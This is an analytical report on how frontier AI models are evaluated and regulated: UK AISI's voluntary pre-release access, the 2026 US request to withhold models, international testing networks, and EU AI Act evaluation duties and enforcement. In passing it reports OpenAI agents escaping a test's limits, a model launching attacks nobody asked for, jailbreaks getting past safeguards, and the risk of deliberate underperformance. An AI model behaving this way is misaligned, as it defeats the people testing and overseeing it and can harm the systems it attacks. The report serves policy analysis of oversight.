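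HC 689 followed a broader proposal from the Joint Committee on Human Rights in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee wants a dedicated AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Its concerns include discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, which AISI's security work mostly leaves out. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one body covering every sector could lack specialist knowledge of how hospitals or law firms use AI. The government had until 14 November to reply.

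### The ministers' defence and the response since

One of several arguments ministers have made for leaving testing voluntary is that technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Narayan told the human rights committee in February 2026 that "static forms of regulation" might not suit how AI was likely to develop, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In a Commons debate two months earlier, covered in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he had similarly said he wanted laws that could adapt and that balanced growth with safety.

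He is probably right about detailed test requirements, since "The Last Ones" may soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. But a law giving AISI a right of access wouldn't have to specify any tests. Parliament could write it in a page and leave AISI free to change its methods every month.

Ministers also prefer to regulate AI "at the point of use", as Narayan told the Commons on 20 May, according to Westminster Brief, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator deals with AI in banks. These regulators already know their sectors, and a model that is harmless in a spreadsheet may be dangerous in an operating theatre. The approach works less well for the abilities that AISI tests. A criminal who uses a model to break into a power company is not a regulated user, and a developer may use a model internally months before releasing a product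 that a sector regulator could examine.

Voluntary testing can also be quicker to set up and easier on business, but waiting for promised rules burdens companies too. The peer who praised AISI's research staff complained that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled, leaving companies to prepare for requirements that might never come.

Pressure grew after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In his October speech, Narayan went a little further than in his earlier statements. He said the government would explore strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities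 (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*). Better defences would help against attacks using any developer's model, but they would not give AISI access to those models.

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons committees. He read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although the institute remained "highly uncertain". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* lists four aims for an international agreement. Two of them, prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on how developers manage risk, overlap with the gaps in HC 689.

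His evidence was not a formal reply to that report. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluations of their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is also due to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. None of these steps would let AISI require a company to give it access to a model.

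Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. Trump, whose country is home to most of the companies concerned, has dismissed the need for such guardrails. HC 689 supports an international agreement but opposes delaying safeguards at home while ministers negotiate one. Governments normally reply to a Commons committee within two months, so the formal answer would be due in mid-January 2027.

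## Sharing models across borders and the 2026 dispute over British access

AISI's access to American models depends on the US government as well as on the companies that build them. This initially seemed like an advantage, because British and American testers could work on the same models and compare findings. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. AISI regained access within weeks, but neither government has published terms that would prevent another interruption.

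### The UK-US partnership

The British and American institutes signed a partnership in April 2024. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says that they agreed to test advanced models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. They also planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*. This was an easy first step because it needed no special permission from a developer.

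By the end of 2024 the institutes had jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development. In the American testers' set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, and the best model they compared it with solved 35%. The difference is only four challenges, which is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking. The result for Sonnet's built-in safeguards was clearer, because publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most cases.

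In joint testing, each institute brings its own tasks, so one can catch something that the other's tests miss, and a developer finds it harder to dismiss a result that two governments agree on. But the partnership was a memorandum of understanding, so the UK could not enforce the promise to share access when the US government later wanted to look at models first.

### A network for test methods

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The European Commission represents the EU. China is not a member, but it presents its own network of institutions, CnAISDA, as a counterpart to the safety institutes. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,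 dropping the word "safety" from its name as the American and British institutes had already done.

One of the network's early joint exercises tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute led it, with testers from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers.

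The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a refusal in English is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request in Telugu. The automated grader's reliability also varied, which matters because most large evaluations depend on such graders. If the grader misreads a refusal in Kiswahili as a helpful answer, the model looks more dangerous in that language than it is. The testers concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human reviewers.

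This work was useful, and no single institute could easily have done it, since few have fluent speakers of all ten languages. But anyone could already download the models. The network helps its members agree on how to test, but does not entitle them to another country's unreleased models.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework. Two institutes that run the same task in the same software can be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the models. In April 2026 the British government promised to publish best practice on evaluation at the institutes' July meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

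### Mythos 5.1

AISI's access still looked secure in June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organizations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The company said in its announcement that these partners were all American organizations and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to add others at home and abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

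About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organizations had. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it. British officials feared a broader shift toward protectionism among American developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

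ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times made the broader claim that it was the first time AISI had missed a major model from any developer before launch. That seems too strong, because a Commons committee found in May 2024 that AISI could not access some developers' models.

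In a letter to Liam Byrne MP published later in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had the model.

If that is right, Anthropic was not singling out AISI to avoid an awkward test. The EU's experience supports this view. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

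It is unclear who made the decision. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that neither side said whether AISI would receive the model later. The wording of Anthropic's announcement suggests that American officials had at least some say in who could use the model.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report in a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard.

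American officials gave two reasons. The first was that they wanted to make sure US systems were safe before partners received the models, as CNA reported. The second was that the developers are American. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The claim about a standing policy is hard to check. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a few weeks earlier. That fits the official's account if American testers had already finished testing Astra, but nobody has said whether they had.

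The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, the agencies have good reason to fix those flaws before more people get access to the model. Adding a second group of testers also creates another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. However, British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American systems also delays protection for British ones.

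The delay could also remove most of the testing time. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 October and plans to launch it on 5 November. If the American review took 30 days, the maximum under Executive Order 14409, AISI would have five days to test the model before launch. The company could postpone the launch, but the request, as reported, did not include a postponement.

American users would also lose the benefit of AISI's testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and found that it sometimes launched attacks nobody had asked for. An American company probably wants to know about such behavior before its customers encounter it.

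Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, doubted that such arguments would matter much. He wrote that a British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign institutes that depend on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the same week as the reported request, which is consistent with McBride's view.

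The British government played the matter down, saying that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and with both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. They had reason to be careful, because Burnham was in New York that week to promote AISI as a leader in global AI safety.

### What Britain got back

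The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough.

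The known terms are thin:

- Developers may share models with AISI before release, under the same voluntary agreements as before.
- Narayan named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.
- He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.
- Neither government published a text, a minimum testing period or a promise about future models.

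Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that figure is the time between two news reports, the Politico story of 24 September and the Telegraph story of 11 October. The White House may have made its request earlier. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had lasted 40 days by 11 October and may have continued.

Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but acknowledged that the arrangement might not last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

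### Would a British law have prevented it?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) had made a related argument in April. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government wrote to business leaders about the cyber risk. Farrell admired the speed but thought the response lacked the crucial legal power to enforce anything.

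The bill MPs have proposed would provide some of that power, and even a narrow version could make an AISI test a condition of sale in Britain. This would have helped more in some of the year's disputes than in others.

A condition on British sales would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organizations. Parliament could write a broader law that also covered models not sold in Britain, but an American company that kept its model in the United States could ignore that law with little consequence.

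The law would have had more effect on Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. To sell them in Britain, the companies would have had to let AISI test them first. They could then have told the White House that its request would cost them British revenue, which is a better argument than goodwill towards a foreign institute. They could also have complied with both governments by launching in Britain a month late. AISI would then have tested the models before British customers got them, but American customers, including any criminals, would already have been using them.

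A British law would be nearly useless against an American export order, because no company would break American export law to satisfy a British regulator. AISI's staff are mostly foreign persons under American rules, so another order like the one on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would stop a developer from giving them a new model without a licence. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption from the June order, but one source put the chance of special treatment for Britain at zero, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

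As far as anyone has reported, the September request was not an order. A British legal duty would carry some weight against a request, but the administration could issue an order instead if it cared enough. A statute would therefore protect AISI better against a reluctant company than against a determined US government. British law has more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than over OpenAI or Anthropic, but DeepMind's parent company is American.

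ENISA's experience also suggests that having a binding AI law does not by itself get testers early access to a model that a company keeps within the US. The EU already has such a law, the AI Act, yet its cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5 and still did not get access to its successor. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, however, so this is imperfect evidence.

### Working with other countries

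Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing companies meet high standards and to research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This work would remain useful if Washington cut off access again. But ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased American model can do, so it is better as insurance against losing early access than as a replacement for it.

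Britain has also been building ties with countries in a similar position. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia to share information on frontier capabilities and develop common testing practice, with the possibility of staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had named France, Germany and Canada as other partners. On 30 November Burnham opened AISI's expertise to other countries generally, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

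Such partnerships spread skills and let smaller institutes avoid repeating each other's work. Their weakness is that none of these countries controls many of the leading models. Kendall noted that five companies based in the US have about 70% of the world's AI computing power. A group of countries could still bargain better than Britain alone, since delaying a launch in all of them at once would be more expensive for a developer.

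### The US-China dialogue

China is outside the network, so the US and China, which together build most frontier models, have to communicate through other channels. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

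Neither measure provides for testing. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington could use an incident channel to tell Beijing quickly that it was an accident, but the channel would not let either side examine the other's models beforehand. The dialogue could eventually cover test methods, which governments can compare without handing over a model, much as the network's members do. Sharing unreleased models looks very unlikely, given that the White House has hesitated to share them even with Britain.

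The next exchange was due by November. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. That should make the channel more useful, since the US government can only warn Beijing about incidents it knows of.

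## The evaluations that EU law requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them. Developers run the tests and judge the results themselves, as they do under the American state laws, but they must give the regulator far more of the evidence. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (see the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

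The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so Meta doesn't yet have to comply for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in July 2026, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this timetable.

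### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". European Commission guidelines treat a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Such a model has systemic risk if it is at least as capable as the leading models of its day, which the Act calls having "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the current text on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

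Under Article 52, as adopted in 2024, a provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model or has it developed) must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that it is developing such a model. The duty can therefore begin before training ends. For example, a company that commits to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can't wait until the run passes the threshold before telling the Commission.

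When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are strong enough (EY, 2025). A company would presumably try this if an expensive training run had produced a mediocre model.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold or that nobody reported to it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. Designation matters most for distilled models. A small model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to imitate a much larger one escapes the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

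A provider can't always avoid the AI Act's rules by keeping a model inside the company. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a provider builds into its own system can count as placed on the market, and the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But a company that used an unreleased model only in California could probably argue that the Act didn't apply to it yet.

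### Four duties in Article 55

The consolidated text of Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, gives providers of these models four extra duties:

- evaluate the model using standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model
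- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

Article 55 doesn't list any dangerous capabilities or set a pass mark, so a provider relying on it alone would have to guess how much testing is enough.

Providers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same four duties. The Act exempts providers of open models without systemic risk from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they qualify if the licence is free and open and they publish the weights and details of the architecture and usage. All providers, open or closed, need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

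### The framework comes first

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) turns these general duties into a procedure that providers should follow from early development until after release.

The provider begins with a safety framework, much like the ones California requires. For each risk, it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

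For hacking, the first tier might be solving beginners' puzzles, the second taking over a small undefended network, and the third breaking into a well-defended company. A provider whose best model had reached the second tier would have to plan safeguards for the third and estimate when its models would reach it, perhaps "between March and December 2027".

The provider must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A provider that notified the Commission on 1 March and planned to release its model on 5 April would have until 22 March, because the pre-release deadline falls first. The provider must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It also chooses points during development for lighter tests, such as each time training compute doubles. After release, it reviews the framework at least once a year.

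### Four risks that every provider must assess

The Code specifies four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for a malicious person to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
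- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The American state laws cover roughly the first three but leave out manipulation.

Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

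A provider has to deal only with the risks on this wider list that it judges to be systemic. One condition is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could argue that emotional dependence on chatbots doesn't qualify, since much weaker models cause it too. Providers can't make this argument about the four specified risks, which they have to assess in every case.

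### What counts as a good evaluation

For each risk, the provider gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare two companies' results.

The Code is stricter about the tests themselves, which must produce accurate results in the test setting, provide evidence about behaviour outside it, and be repeatable. Running a hacking test many times and keeping its tasks out of the training data would help with accuracy. Explaining how the test's simulated network differs from a real one would help readers judge what the score means outside the test.

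Testers must also try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as people who might misuse the model would. If the provider's scenario involves a criminal gang with specialized attack software, typing a few questions into a chat window is not enough. The methods must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, and the provider must test its safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

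The Code expects the testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown, for example, by a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The team should get enough computing power and time (at least 20 business days for most evaluations). It should also have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider considerable discretion, although the AI Office can ask it to justify its choices.

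The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may also have to restrict or withdraw the model.

This is harder for open-weight models, because safeguards have to suit the way a provider releases its model, and refusal training alone isn't enough for a model that anyone can download. The Code's examples of safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data and delaying publication of the weights. Providers have to protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. A closed model that is less capable than some downloadable model is exempt from all the security measures, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

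Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which generally allow a developer to accept more risk when a rival has already released a similarly dangerous model. The AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office wants companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

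Such clauses have some merit, because a closed chatbot prevents little harm by refusing to explain what a downloadable one explains freely. But the AI Office's restrictive position seems right. If every company measures its risk against the least careful competitor, safeguards can weaken across the industry without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable.

### When outsiders have to test

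The provider must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risk, with two exceptions. Government institutes such as the UK's AISI seem to fit the Code's definition of independence, so an AISI test could help a provider meet this EU requirement.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no other known reason to expect more risk. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk. For example, if the reference model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the provider could skip the outside cyber test for a new model that solves 38% and meets the other conditions, but not for one that solves 55%.

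The provider must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025 can also qualify, so outsiders may never have tested the reference model either. This matters little for new flagship models, which usually score well above anything from early 2025, and more for the smaller models that companies sell alongside them.

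The second exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't appoint any. As an example of a proper search, the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days. The provider then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because few organizations have the necessary skills and the Code sets no minimum fee. A company could offer unattractive terms and report that nobody suitable had applied.

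Outside testers who take part may get less time than the 20 business days that the Code recommends. Anthropic had already signed the Code when it gave outside testers less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than recommended. However, the 20 days are guidance rather than a fixed minimum, and the Commission did not yet have enforcement powers.

### The model report

Before release, the provider must write up all of this in a model report, which includes:

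- how it built the model and how it expects people to use it
- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind
- the results of all relevant evaluations and how the testers obtained them
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months

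The samples are a clever requirement, because they let officials see what happened in a test instead of relying on a score. If a software fault had spoiled 40% of the attempts, five samples would include at least one spoiled attempt with probability

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

or 92%. For a fault that affected only 5% of attempts, the figure drops to about 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples if it is suspicious.

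The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report and may not receive it until launch day. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days (about three weeks) after launch. Until then, the AI Office gets an interim report that gives the provider's reasons for going ahead with the launch but can omit the test results. Thousands of people could download an open-weight model in that time.

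Providers can't redact the report for commercial reasons, but they can remove material if national security law requires it. An American company might therefore have to leave out what it learned from the NSA's classified tests.

The public sees much less, because providers publish a summary only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial details. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called for more guidance on when companies should release these summaries and what to include in them.

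There is little evidence from 2026 about what the reports contain, because the full versions are confidential. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI described in July how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code. Such a description can show which procedures a company has, but outsiders would need the detailed results and samples that go to the AI Office to judge how well the company applied them to a particular model.

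### After release

Providers must monitor a model once people are using it, for example by collecting user feedback or searching public forums for signs of misuse. At the July meeting, the AI Office presented ways to assess risks with data on real-world use, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A company might learn from such data that a model it tested as an office assistant was mostly writing code for other AI agents.

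Independent researchers also get free access for this purpose, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The provider can't retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Partnership on AI wants stronger legal protection for evaluators, which seems sensible because the system depends heavily on people willing to criticize large companies.

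A company must update the report when something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model, such as giving it new tools, affects that case, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The company should also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions.

For serious incidents, the Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

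| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The Code gives a provider longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because an attack may still be spreading when the provider discovers it. After the first report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike the American state laws, the Code makes theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody is hurt.

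### What the Code does legally

Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The presumption means that regulators must assume a provider is meeting the duties those standards cover unless they can show otherwise. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code does not create the presumption, although commentators often say it does. Article 56, which deals with how the codes are drawn up, doesn't create one either, and the Code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

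Companies can still use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But a provider has to follow the Code as well as sign it, and one that skipped a required outside evaluation would have little evidence of compliance to show the AI Office.

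A provider that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Who signed and who refused

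As of April 2026, the Commission listed 28 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and many smaller companies. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that develop the most advanced models.

xAI signed only that chapter. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to demonstrate in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

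Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does go into more detail than Article 55 of the Act, which doesn't mention outside evaluators or random samples. But refusing to sign arguably leaves Meta with more legal uncertainty, because it has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept.

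Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the code either, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Chinese developers make well-regarded open-weight models, so their absence matters more than it would if all frontier developers were American.

### Marking their own work

The obvious criticism of this system is that providers assess their own models. A company chooses the capability tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model is safe enough to sell. It also makes the initial decision on whether it needs outside evaluators. The first draft of the Code was stricter about outside testing. It required enough independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The final version doesn't give the AI Office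 a routine testing role.

The Commission can check the providers' work. The AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand access to models and impose fines. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission sent requests for information on safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, late that month and was still reviewing the answers in October. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

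Officials can check the paperwork fairly well. They can see whether a report is missing its samples, or whether a company's reason for not using outside evaluators is convincing. But like the auditors in Illinois, they would struggle to notice that the tests had missed a dangerous capability. They would need their own experts to do that. Christoph describes the unit that supervises these models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

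Stricter rules on outside evaluation would help in the meantime, and they would not require officials to test every model themselves. The AI Office could require providers to get its approval when they claim to have found no suitable evaluator, and it could keep a public list of qualified evaluators.

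## The European Commission's power to test models itself

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and test it, so it no longer has to rely on the provider's own results. The AI Office does this work on the Commission's behalf. Providers don't need the Commission's approval or a completed test before they launch a model. By early December, the Commission had announced information requests under its new powers, but no tests, orders or fines.

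### From information requests to fines

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over these providers:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state the legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Test the model | It must have one of two grounds and consult the AI Board |
| 93 | Require compliance, new safeguards or withdrawal from the market | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
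| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can request the documents that a provider must already keep, such as its model report, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026, the Commission must set a deadline in the request and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

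Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation, rather than paperwork alone, has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't have to meet this condition to request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, although a company would surely challenge a withdrawal that wasn't based on a test. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

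A provider can avoid an order by promising safeguards in talks with the AI Office. As Christoph points out, the Commission can then make the promises binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the percentage gives

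0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

which is far above €15 million, so the limit is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory have to pay 15% of it.

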